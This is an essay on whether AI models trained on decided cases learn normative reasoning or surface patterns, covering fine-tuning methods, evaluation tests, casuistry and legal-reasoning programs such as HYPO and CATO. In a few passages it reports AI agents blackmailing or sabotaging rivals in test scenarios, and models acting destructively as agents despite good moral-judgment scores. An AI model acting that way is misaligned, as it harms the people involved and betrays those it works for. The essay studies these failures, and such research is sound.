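# Training AI values on decided cases: does a model learn normative reasoning or surface patterns?

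## What it means to train an AI on decided cases

A decided case is a record of a situation, the verdict someone reached on it and the reasons they gave. Courts produce decided cases, and so do hospital ethics boards, professional tribunals and online forums where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. A collection of cases that guides later decisions is called a precedent corpus. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and decided cases are unusually concrete texts about right and wrong. Several researchers therefore propose using them to give AI systems good normative judgment, meaning judgment about what someone ought to do. For example, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) draws on legal rules and methods of interpretation. It is unclear whether a model trained on decided cases learns to weigh what the judges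 weighed or learns which words tend to appear when one side wins.

In an invented case from the ethics board of a pharmacists' association, a pharmacist fills a prescription for epilepsy medicine and recognises the customer as a school bus driver. She urges him to tell his employer about his seizures, and he refuses. She then phones the bus company and tells it only that he has a condition that makes driving unsafe. He complains. The board finds the disclosure justified because his driving put others in serious danger, she had first asked him to report his seizures himself, and she revealed only what the company needed to know. These three reasons together are the holding, the grounds of the decision that bind later boards.

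### How a model can meet the case

A model first encounters decided cases in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. If the board's decision is in that text, the model learns to predict every word of it, including the name of the bus company as much as the word "justified". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) likens models to judges, who extrapolate from the patterns in earlier decisions to the case before them, and describes training data as AI's term for what law calls precedent. The comparison is incomplete, because a judge who follows the bus driver's case should do so for its reasons, and pretraining treats those reasons like any other part of the text.

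Case-based training proper comes later and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by training it further, specifically on cases. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning on outcomes alone, developers show the model the facts and train it to answer "justified" or "not justified". Each case then supplies a single bit of guidance, and the model can learn to use anything in the facts that helps predict the answer. In fine-tuning on outcomes with reasons, the model must also reproduce the reasons, which here are the danger, the earlier request and the limited disclosure. It could still learn to write like an ethics board without any of these reasons affecting its verdict.

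In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and a score for that answer adjusts the weights. The score can depend on the verdict alone or also on the reasoning. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, rewarded both in training on Korean civil and administrative judgments. They broke 24,406 judgments down into trees of issues, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion, and marked answers out of ten: five points for the right final order, up to two for raising the issues the court raised, and up to three for settling them as the court did. A small model trained on this score reached the right final order more often and settled more issues correctly, but it raised fewer issues than before, apparently because leaving out a subtle issue lowers the score less than getting it wrong. In the pharmacist's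 case, such a model might reach a firm conclusion about the danger but not raise the issue of whether she said too much. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a looser reward, in which a second model grades each answer for logical consistency, legal validity and agreement with the expected outcome.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a new question arrives, software finds similar cases and adds them to the model's input, an idea behind the "case repositories" that some researchers have begun to build. The model then reads the bus driver's case along with the question, and the result depends on what the model could already do with such a case.

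### Starting from rules instead

The main alternatives start from written rules. In constitutional AI, developed at the AI company Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022), a model answers provocative requests, criticises its answers against a short list of principles (the constitution), and rewrites them. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewrites. A model then picks the better of two answers according to the principles, and those choices train a preference model that supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) goes further by teaching the model the text of the rules. The developers put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and collect answers whose reasoning refers to them. They then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompt and answers, so that it has to recall the rules.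 Finally, they apply reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the rules.

OpenAI's reason for this is that a model that sees only labelled examples must "reverse engineer" the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries of that standard poorly placed. Nobody could work out from the bus driver's case alone whether a delivery driver's seizures would count as serious danger. Caputo instead sees a weakness in rules. A model told to respect "fairness" takes the word's meaning from its pretraining text, while a set of cases shows how the word is used.

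In practice, developers mix the two approaches. The constitution that Anthropic adopted in January 2026 gives reasons for its demands, because Anthropic believes models need them to handle new situations. Claude also uses the document to write example conversations for later training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds cases to deliberative alignment.

### Two hypotheses that predict the same score

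Suppose a model fine-tuned on the board's decisions predicts its verdicts correctly 95% of the time. One hypothesis is that the model has learned transferable normative reasoning, so its verdicts depend on danger, prior request and restraint, and will still do so when the trade, the people and the wording are new. The rival hypothesis is that it has learned surface patterns, which are features of the text that correlate with the outcome without justifying it. For example, most of the disclosures the board approved may have involved vehicles. The board also writes up the facts after reaching its decision, so it may dwell on a pharmacist's patience when it has decided to clear her. The model could also have learned a mixture, reasoning correctly about danger but relying on surface patterns for everything else.

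The worry extends to models that give reasons, since a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026).

Developers often test a model on held-out cases, which they set aside before training. If these come from the same collection as the training cases, high accuracy on them doesn't show whether the model learned normative reasoning or a surface pattern. Suppose the board mentions a vehicle in 95% of the disclosures it approves and 5% of those it condemns. A model that has learned only "vehicle means justified" will score 95% in training and about 95% on the held-out cases, because the same pattern holds in both. A model that applies the three conditions might also score 95%, since boards are not perfectly consistent. Each model is then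 wrong on 5% of cases, and one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 10% of cases. Adding more held-out cases from the same collection would only make the accuracy estimates more precise.

Something similar has happened in safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling those in Anthropic's test of "agentic misalignment", in which an AI can blackmail someone or sabotage a rival to reach its goal. Training on good behaviour in these dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test but not on a separate automated audit. Many moral evaluations could miss such a difference. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models can match human judgments.

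### Four tests that can separate them

The remedy is to test the model on cases where the two hypotheses predict different verdicts. One way is to change the domain. For example, a model trained on cases about pharmacists can be asked about an accountant who learns from a client's books that the client's crane company has skipped its safety inspections. The accountant urges the client to report it and, when he refuses, tells the regulator that one fact. The case has no pharmacy or bus, but the same considerations apply. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its cases differ in kind from the training cases. *MoralReason* (2025) reports success on a test of this type. It used 680 ambiguous scenarios to train models to reason within a named ethical theory. On scenarios outside the training distribution, the models' alignment with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which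 judges acts by their consequences for welfare, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties.

Both success and failure on a transfer test can be misleading. A model may handle the accountant case well because of its pretraining, so researchers need to test the same model before training it on any decided cases. A model may also be right not to transfer a verdict, for example if accountants owe their clients a stricter duty of confidentiality than pharmacists do.

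Paired cases stay closer to the original cases. If the bus driver had given up driving a month before the phone call, the danger would be gone and the verdict should flip. Changing the town or giving the pharmacist ten more years in the job should leave the verdict the same. A model that relies on the words "school bus" will probably miss the first change. The test needs both kinds of edit, because a model could pass on irrelevant edits alone by never changing its verdict, or on relevant edits alone by always changing it.

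It is hard to write pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to vary a question about a mobile-game company along a dimension that lawyers had picked out, whether its advertisers also collect user data. The variants also differ in phrasing, as "I run" becomes "I operate" and then "I am the proprietor". They were meant to fill out a collection, but if they were used in a paired test, a changed answer could come from the phrasing.

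A test set can isolate one condition of the rule by varying only that condition. In a hypothetical set of 200 held-out cases, half the disclosures are justified. Of the 100 unjustified ones, 92 involved no serious danger, and 8 failed only because the pharmacist never spoke to the customer first. A model that has learned only the danger condition gets 192 right, or 96%. In a second set, danger is always present, the pharmacist always reveals as little as possible, and only the earlier conversation varies, missing in half the cases. The same model approves every disclosure and scores 50%. A separate set for each condition would show which parts of the holding the model has learned. However, someone must know the rule in advance, which is easy when the board is invented, but people often disagree about what a real board's rule is.

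The remaining test compares what the model relies on with what experts rely on. Ethicists could mark the sentences in the bus driver's case that bear on the verdict. Researchers could then delete each sentence in turn to see which deletions change the model's answer, or ask the model for its reasons and compare them with the marked sentences. Some of this can be measured with real cases. Lee and colleagues found that two groups of lawyers largely agreed on whether AI answers had raised and correctly settled each issue in a judgment. Their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum. AI graders were more lenient and accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right one.

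Models can lack the skill of picking out what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that standard moral scenarios already highlight the relevant features. When they placed those features among irrelevant details, several models did worse than human participants, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. A model that handles the driver's case well when the seizures are highlighted might miss them if they were mentioned once in four pages of pharmacy records.

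A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of how it reasons than whether its verdict changes when facts are deleted, because a model can give good reasons without having used them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' moral explanations on a scale of moral development where most human adults are at Stage 4. The explanations clustered at the highest stages regardless of the model's size or training. The paper hypothesizes that alignment training teaches the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it, which it calls "moral ventriloquism."

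### Predicting a verdict and acting on it

A model could pass all four tests and still behave badly, because the tests concern its verdicts on other people's conduct. A pharmacy owner might put the same model in charge of correspondence, give it access to prescriptions and an email account, and tell it never to lose a customer. If it then comes across the bus driver's prescription, it has to decide whether to alert anyone. Fine-tuning on the board's verdicts trained it only to predict what the board would say about a pharmacist in that position.

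*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an act is morally right, whether people would do it ("Do people report?"), and whether the model would ("Do you report?"). A model trained on decided cases has learned to answer a fourth question, what this board would decide. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap between a model's judgment and its conduct. It asks the model what is right in a third-person scenario, then places it in a matching scenario as an agent and logs what it does. Where the two diverge, the model has acted against its own stated judgment. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents, and models with good scores on moral judgment can act destructively when their goals conflict or others put pressure on them.

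Training a model to give ethical advice can also improve its own conduct, however. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of this advice reduced the model's own misconduct as an agent as much as roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas built to resemble the test did. Giving this advice was quite different from predicting verdicts, because the model offered its own view, with reasons, in answers rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution. The researchers also checked whether models trained on documents about the constitution had merely memorised it. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had partly absorbed it. But the models' answers still differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or "what do you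 think", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model.

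## The philosophical case for and against learning ethics from cases

The idea that people can learn ethics from cases is much older than AI. Its classic form is casuistry, moral reasoning that starts from clear cases and works by analogy to harder ones. Jesuit confessors practised it most intensively between about 1550 and 1650, when old rules no longer fit new circumstances. For example, readers had for centuries taken a 1237 ruling by Pope Gregory IX to forbid maritime insurance. Once Europeans were trading with Asia and the Americas, a ban on insuring the voyages was unthinkable, and merchants took the question to university scholars. "Casuistry" later became a word for slippery excuses. The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to revive the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and much of the modern debate about cases and principles responds to their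 book.

### How a casuist reaches a verdict

Jonsen and Toulmin hold that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising paradigm cases, plain examples of cruelty or fairness that even a small child "knows at a glance". A casuist settles harder cases by comparing them with these. *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) explains how Jonsen later turned this approach into a procedure for hospitals. The ethicist first asks about the medical facts, the patient's preferences and quality of life, and the wider context. Each question leads to others. For instance, a refusal of treatment counts for less if the patient does not understand it or someone is pressing him to refuse. The answers should show which maxims conflict, such as "do no harm" and the rule that patients may decide about their own treatment.

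The ethicist then orders similar cases from the clearest to the one at hand. For withdrawing life support, the clearest case is a patient whose brain has died, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, and then patients with diminished mental capacity. Almost everyone agrees about the clearest case, but fewer people agree about cases further from it, so the ethicist should be less confident about those. The resulting rules hold with certainty only in typical conditions.

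In casuistry, the circumstances of a case determine how far it lies from its paradigm. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), imagines a nursing home whose medical director wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse food, although the patients cannot consent. A casuist would compare this study with the paradigm of wrongful research, the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, by looking at who the subjects are, what the researchers do to them, and where and when. The paradigm suggests that research without consent is always wrong, but filming meals in a regulated home, with the family's consent and an ethics committee watching, is so far from lethal experiments in a death camp that it may be permissible. The casuist uses these details to judge how much consent matters, rather than fixing its weight in advance.

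Arras also gives the best reason for trusting cases. People are surer that the Nazi experiments were wrong than of any theory about why, and they would drop a theory that approved of the experiments. If verdicts on clear cases are the most reliable moral data available, a learner should start from them. But a precedent corpus is a poor sample of such verdicts. As Caputo notes in discussing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the disputes that reach court often fall where a rule is vague, which is where casuists would be least confident. A model whose values training used only such disputes might never see clear cases there, and would have to learn them from pretraining.

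### Agreeing on the verdict but not on the reasons

Toulmin's main evidence came from his time on the staff of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which began work in 1974. Its eleven members usually agreed on recommendations, even detailed ones. When they asked which principles justified their agreement, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. As Toulmin put it, "they could not agree why they agreed about it" (quoted in Benjamin, 1995, *The Value of Consensus*). This suggests that people share more moral knowledge about cases than about principles, and that a collection of verdicts could guide an AI system without anyone first settling which moral theory is true.

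The commission is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the National Academies, it also developed the general principles behind its recommendations, in the Belmont Report. And a group can have other motives for agreeing. Benjamin quotes the chairman of a later US commission as saying that a body with no power except persuasion needs near-unanimity to have any effect. Britain's Warnock committee was divided over research on human embryos, and it recommended allowing the research only for the first 14 days after fertilisation, which Benjamin reads as a compromise. A learner who tried to infer the committee's beliefs about embryos from the 14-day limit would arrive at a view that neither of the opposing camps held.

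Studying a case sometimes produces no agreement. One hospital ethics committee spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse lifesaving blood transfusions, then gave up and only described the competing principles. Some members saw one patient with a right to refuse, while some physicians saw two patients. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that casuistry depends on practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which requires a view of which goods are at stake, so people who disagree about those goods are unlikely to converge by studying cases.

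### Laxity and relevance

In the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), the most famous attack on casuistry, Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit confessors of using clever distinctions to treat rich sinners leniently. He attacked probabilism, the doctrine that a person may follow an opinion if a respectable theologian supports it, even when the opposite opinion is more probable. With enough theologians to choose from, a confessor could find support for almost anything. A large precedent corpus has the same weakness if its user can choose which case to follow.

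Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal described an abuse of the method. A casuist who must start from the nearest paradigm and consider every relevant circumstance cannot pick the most convenient opinion. Principles are open to the same abuse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo discusses, gives the example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Justice Holmes used an analogy, but Sunstein thinks the decision really rested on a very general principle of public welfare, which Holmes never tested against other precedents. Jonsen and Toulmin's reply is fair as far as it goes, but it assumes that the casuist can tell which paradigm is nearest.

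Arras doubts that cases alone can settle which line of precedents a new case belongs with, because choosing one requires norms of relevance, stated or unstated. If a doctor stops feeding a dying patient through a tube, some will compare it to killing and others to ending a treatment that no longer works. How they describe the act determines which paradigm case they apply, and that largely settles their verdict. Stevens (2016) finds the same difficulty in legal precedent, since someone can always find some similarity or difference between two cases.

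Tom Beauchamp, a leading defender of principles in medical ethics, objected that facts alone do not decide cases. Hanson answers that this assumes a sharp split between facts and values. On Hanson's view, a report that a nurse "betrayed" a patient's confidence already contains a judgment, so it marks some of the case's relevant features. But then the learner inherits the judgment of whoever wrote the report. Arras points out that doctors, nurses and social workers supplied most of the early case studies in medical ethics, which ran to a few paragraphs and rarely covered how patients saw their own illness.

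The other reply is to give principles a role again. Moderate casuists treat a principle as a store of past value judgments that guides new decisions and changes in response to them. John Rawls called the goal of this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. People revise their principles to fit their firmest judgments about cases, and revise less firm judgments to fit their principles, until they are all coherent. Beauchamp and James Childress, whose four principles of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice dominated medical ethics, also came to accept this method. Arras concludes that casuists and defenders of principles disagree much less than they seem to.

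The objection succeeds against the view that verdicts are enough, but it gives little support to starting from rules instead. A rule that doctors must serve the "best interests" of a severely impaired newborn does not settle whether those interests lie in staying alive, avoiding pain or having some chance of a flourishing life. Whether a model learns from cases or from a constitution, it also has to learn what matters from another source.

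### Can the same feature count both ways?

Casuists and their critics mostly assume that some features matter morally and that the problem is to find them. Moral particularists question whether a feature that matters in one case must matter in the same way in the next. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, no reason in another and a reason against it in a third. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy thinks it is no reason at all if they stole the book from a library. In law, Wright uses "particularism" for approaches that strongly play down rules, principles and tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* places some kinds of casuistry at the particularist end of a spectrum and mid-level principles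 at the other end.

The invented case of the pharmacist and the bus driver shows what this would mean for a learner. The board counted it in her favour that she spoke to the driver before phoning his employer. But if she realised that a customer was using his sleeping pills to drug his wife, speaking to him first would warn him and put his wife in more danger, so the same feature would count against her.

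Generalists, who believe that ethics rests on principles, can answer that the feature was badly described. The pharmacist gave someone a fair chance to put things right when this added no danger, and that may always count in her favour. W. D. Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in the same direction even when others outweigh them. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons can reverse but deny that this refutes principles, because a principle can state when a reason reverses.

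In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that if right acts had no pattern in common, people could not learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Particularists can reply that a person may learn a pattern without being able to state it, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style. Trained neural networks make this reply more plausible, since they successfully sort new examples by rules that nobody has written down. But particularists who reply this way accept that right acts share a pattern, so the remaining disagreement is about how complicated that pattern is.

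That greatly affects how many cases a learner needs. Suppose cases differ in twenty yes-or-no features. If each feature always counts in the same direction with the same strength, the learner has to estimate only twenty weights and a threshold. If the effect of any feature can depend on all the others, there are 1,048,576 combinations, each of which might need its own verdict. No particularist thinks ethics is that irregular, but the more irregular it is, the less a learner can infer about a new combination from old ones.

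Generalists and particularists would also interpret a failed transfer test differently. On the simplest generalist view, a model that has learned why the pharmacist's warning mattered should apply the lesson to accountants, and failure suggests that it never learned the reason. A particularist would expect some failures even from a model that had understood every pharmacy case, and would recommend more varied cases rather than more of the same kind. Test cases in which a familiar feature counts for the opposite side from usual, like the man drugging his wife, would be especially informative. Many formal models of precedent cannot represent such cases because they assign each factor permanently to one side.

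### Finitely many verdicts, too many rules

Even if ethics follows simple principles, a learner has to identify them from a limited number of verdicts. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing in his earlier answers rules this out. Saul Kripke gave a more precise version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined "quus", an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, all their answers fit both operations.

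Hart made a similar point about conduct, as Caputo recounts. A father takes off his hat before entering church to show his son how to behave, but the boy cannot tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. He might wonder whether it matters which hand his father uses or how fast he moves.

Many different rules can fit the same set of decided cases. Suppose the pharmacists' board deals with cases that differ in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible kinds. It has decided one case of each of 200 kinds, leaving 824 open. A complete rule assigns a verdict to every kind, so 2^824 rules, or about 10^248, agree with all 200 decisions. For any open kind, the disclosure is right under exactly half of those rules and wrong under the other half, so the past verdicts alone give no guidance about it. If the number of features were unlimited, infinitely many rules would fit.

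Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that any fact about a person makes it true that they meant "plus" and not "quus". If the sceptic is right, written rules have the same problem as cases, because people have also applied the words "serious danger" only finitely many times. The more modest argument about evidence is therefore the one that matters for choosing between cases and a constitution. Philosophers have proposed several ways to narrow the range of rules that fit the evidence.

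Stated reasons help the most. If the board explains that only danger, a prior request and limited disclosure matter, the 1,024 kinds of case reduce to eight, leaving at most 256 possible rules. One decision of each kind would then determine the rule. This is a strong argument for training on cases with their reasons attached, but it works only if the stated reasons are the ones that decided the case and the learner applies the words as the board does. Wittgenstein's problem applies to the second condition, because a rule for interpreting "serious danger" would itself need interpreting. Another difficulty is that the people deciding a case may not share the same reasons. Members of the National Commission would have given several incompatible sets of reasons for one recommendation.

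Shared dispositions may stop the regress. Wittgenstein's pupil is strange because people with ordinary training continue to 1,002, and they agree on this without consulting an interpretation. Kripke objects that a disposition shows only what someone will do, including their mistakes, and not what they ought to do. This objection matters less for practical purposes, because a disposition to agree with competent judges on new cases would still be very useful. Pretraining on human writing may give a model something like this disposition, but, as the quus example shows, agreeing with people on familiar cases doesn't prove that it will agree with them on new ones.

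A preference for simpler rules would exclude quus, because its definition needs an arbitrary exception at 57. But simplicity depends partly on the vocabulary used to state the rule, as Nelson Goodman showed with invented colour words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). And in moral cases the simplest rule may be wrong. The surface pattern "vehicle means justified" uses one feature, while the board's true holding uses three. A learner that prefers simple rules will choose the surface pattern unless some of its training cases count against that pattern.

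Together these replies show that learning ethics from cases is possible, as everyday life suggests. They also imply that success depends less on the verdicts than on what the learner brings to them, and only experiments can establish what a particular model brings.

### Sunstein and Dworkin on following precedent

Legal theorists disagree about what judges should do when several possible rules fit the existing decisions, a problem known as underdetermination. Caputo compares two answers. In Sunstein's, lawyers reason by analogy, forming low-level principles that account for particular judgments and applying them to new cases without going deeper than each case requires. This produces incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept an outcome and a narrow explanation for it but disagree about fundamentals. Sunstein values these agreements because they let people with different religions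 and philosophies live under one law. Toulmin describes the National Commission as working in much the same way.

Sunstein accepts the relevance objection in full, writing that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways. He answers that settled judgments about particular cases support one another, and that truth in law may be nothing more than their coherence. In later work he concedes that this does not fully solve the problem and that analogy needs some theory. Settled judgments can also change. His examples in 1993 included *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A model trained on precedents from before 2022 would have learned to reason from *Roe*.

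Ronald Dworkin thought judges must look for the principles that best justify past decisions. His ideal judge, Hercules, begins with candidate theories and discards any that conflict with most of the important precedents. He then tests the remaining theories against the legal system as a whole. If several survive, he chooses the one that shows the legal record in its best moral light, considering both justice and the community's sense of fairness.

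Dworkin's test of fit in *Law's Empire* (1986) requires more than statistical agreement with past decisions. He discusses *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case in which a woman suffered shock after seeing her injured family in hospital. Earlier successful claimants had been at or near the scene of the accident. Hercules, Dworkin's imagined judge, considers six theories, one of which is that people have a right to compensation for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. He rejects it because it states no principle of justice and does not connect the line it draws to any wider moral consideration. That theory is very close to a surface pattern, and maximising fit alone gives no grounds for rejecting it.

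Dworkin's method, like reflective equilibrium, allows a judge to treat some past decisions as mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning treats every verdict as a correct answer unless developers remove it first. A drawback of Dworkin's method is that its results depend on the judge's own moral views. Dworkin admitted that each judge develops an individual working conception of law and decides partly by "feel or instinct". Sunstein's judge is more predictable when a case is close to existing precedents but has less guidance when a new case resembles none of them.

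### Caputo's translation into AI training

Caputo maps these theories onto methods of alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values. Dworkin's fit corresponds to pretraining, and the search for the best light corresponds to fine-tuning on a constitution. Sunstein's analogies correspond to the case repositories of Feng and colleagues, who cite Sunstein's work and whose team Caputo has since begun working with. Caputo acknowledges that the comparison between fit and pretraining is loose, because Hercules rejects theories that state no principle of justice, while pretraining absorbs whatever patterns the text contains, including prejudice.

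Training on principles and training on cases both leave gaps that the model must fill. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model trained on roughly one principle, to do what is good for humanity, detected harm better than one trained on human ratings, but they warned that this leaves the model to interpret the principle. Caputo proposes a constitution in which higher principles govern conflicts among the others and protect minorities, with decided examples attached to each principle. In case repositories, by contrast, experts choose the dimensions along which cases vary, such as a user's age, and nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate along other dimensions.

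Caputo's preferred remedy combines the two. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate cases to test them, and people would decide those cases and give their reasons. Where people who had chosen different principles picked the same outcome, the model would have an incompletely theorized agreement to reason from. The idea is attractive because it would collect reasons as well as verdicts and show where the reasons diverge. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out whether it improves alignment.

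Caputo's proposal to remove the experts from the first stage looks doubtful. Caputo argues that their choice of dimensions excludes other people's views, and wants the relevant similarities to emerge as a model varies the cases. But the experts were supplying the norms of relevance that Arras found missing from cases. Caputo acknowledges that covering almost all possible cases would be impracticable, and even ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of case. Publicly chosen principles could do some of the experts' work, provided that people also explain which facts in each case led to their decision.

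## How AI and law has formalised reasoning from precedent

In a series of defective-product cases, New York courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly alike because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. Everyday descriptions of these objects would not group them together. The judges supplied what Arras called norms of relevance, and a computer also needs such norms to reason from precedent. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have tried to write these norms down precisely enough for a program to apply, first for US trade secret law and later for professional ethics.

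### How HYPO argued a case

US trade secret law protects valuable information if its owner took reasonable care to keep it secret and somebody else obtained or used it improperly. HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, could argue such disputes for either side. Its basic unit was the dimension, an aspect of a case that can strengthen or weaken one side's position by degrees. On the disclosure dimension, for example, the claim of the plaintiff (the company that sues) gets weaker the more outsiders it has told. For each dimension, the programmers specified when it applies, which fact determines a case's position on it, and which side gains when that fact changes. The finished program had 13 dimensions and 33 cases.

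In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) run HYPO on a dispute modelled on a real one. Crown Industries had developed a power pack for automatic doors and accused a rival, Kawneer, of copying it. Crown had already revealed its design to a few outsiders. HYPO first found that only one dimension applied, disclosure. It also listed near misses, dimensions that meet some but not all of their conditions for applying. One was restricted disclosure, which helps a plaintiff if the outsiders promised to keep the secret.

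HYPO then ranked its precedents by how closely they matched the dispute. One precedent was more on point than another if it shared with the dispute every dimension that the other did, and at least one more. If each precedent shared a dimension that the other did not, HYPO left the two unranked, even if one shared more dimensions overall, and they offered separate ways to argue. Kawneer's most on-point cases were *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which companies had disclosed their secrets and lost, while Crown had no equally close case.

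HYPO generated its argument in three steps. For Kawneer, it cited *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, because those plaintiffs had also told outsiders. For Crown, it distinguished *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, and cited *Data General* as a counterexample, because the plaintiff there had told 6,000 and still won. It then distinguished *Data General* on Kawneer's behalf, because those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

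HYPO could also change the facts to show how the argument would shift. If the outsiders in Crown's case had promised confidentiality, the restricted disclosure dimension would apply. *Data General* would then share two dimensions with the dispute, giving Crown a closer precedent than any of Kawneer's. HYPO could generate the pairs of cases needed for a paired test because its dimensions already marked which facts were relevant.

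The court in the real Crown case also relied on *Midland-Ross*, which is encouraging but only one example. HYPO produced the best arguments it could find for each side rather than a verdict, because Ashley and Rissland thought that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer". Fine-tuning on outcomes alone discards information about the arguments, because the label "defendant won" is the same whether the plaintiff's argument was hopeless or nearly succeeded.

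### From dimensions to factors

At the University of Pittsburgh, Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program that taught law students to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with 26 factors, which are either present or absent and always favour the same side. For example, "security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "information reverse-engineerable" (others could work out the secret by taking the product apart) favours the defendant. Factors make cases easy to compare, but they lose detail. The handful of outsiders in Crown's case and the hundred in *Midland-Ross* both become "disclosed to outsiders", so CATO cannot make HYPO's first argument for Crown.

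In CATO, a difference between two cases is a distinction only if it makes the new case weaker for the side that won the precedent. Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent in which the defendant had bribed an employee. If the new case involves no bribe, the defendant can use that difference to distinguish the precedent. If only the new case involves a bribe, the difference helps the plaintiff, so it is not a distinction.

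CATO also linked factors to more abstract concerns in a hierarchy. Bribery and deception, for example, both suggest that the defendant used questionable means. If a precedent involved bribery and the new case does not, the plaintiff can downplay the difference by showing deception, which supports the same concern. Without such a substitute, the defendant can emphasise the difference. This partly answers the objection that a lawyer can always find some difference between two cases. The hierarchy explains why some differences matter more than others, though people supplied that explanation when they drew it.

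Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus developed issue-based prediction, which used factors to predict verdicts. It divided a trade secret claim into five issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the owner had kept it secret. The program decided each issue from the relevant factors and precedents, then combined the answers with a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. It correctly predicted 91.8% of outcomes in 184 cases. A general-purpose program that learned rules from the same kind of data reached 88%, or about seven fewer cases. Versions of CATO and HYPO adapted for prediction scored 77% and 68%, largely because they often gave no answer, though HYPO was right 93% of the time when it gave one.

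These scores are high for such small collections. The rule learner's result suggests that this is because legal experts had already reduced each case to a short list of relevant facts. With those facts, even a method with no information about the structure of trade secret law could predict most outcomes.

### When must a court follow a precedent?

A program can find good arguments without determining when a precedent binds a court. The philosopher John Horty defined two models of when it does. In the result model, a court must follow a precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. This means that the new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor favouring the loser that the precedent lacked. Otherwise the court may decide either way. The earlier court's reasons make no difference.

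Under the result model, one missing factor can be enough to free a court from a precedent. With 26 factors, there are 2^26 (about 67 million) possible descriptions of a case, and no legal system has decided more than a tiny fraction of them. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) finds that far fewer precedents are needed if courts compare cases issue by issue. Each question in its tree of issues depends directly on at most five factors or other questions, so at most 32 cases would settle any one question, and fewer than 150 would settle them all.

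Horty's other model, the reason model, takes account of the court's holding. It develops a proposal by Grant Lamond, who argued in *Do precedents create rules?* that later courts must treat an earlier decision as having weighed the reasons correctly. Under the definitions in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026), a case consists of the set X of factors present, the winning side s, and the holding R, which is a set of factors from X that all favour s. The decision implies that any set V of factors for s that includes all of R outranks any set U made up only of the losing side's factors in X. In symbols, U < V whenever U ⊆ X⁻ and R ⊆ V, where X⁻ is the set of the loser's factors in X.

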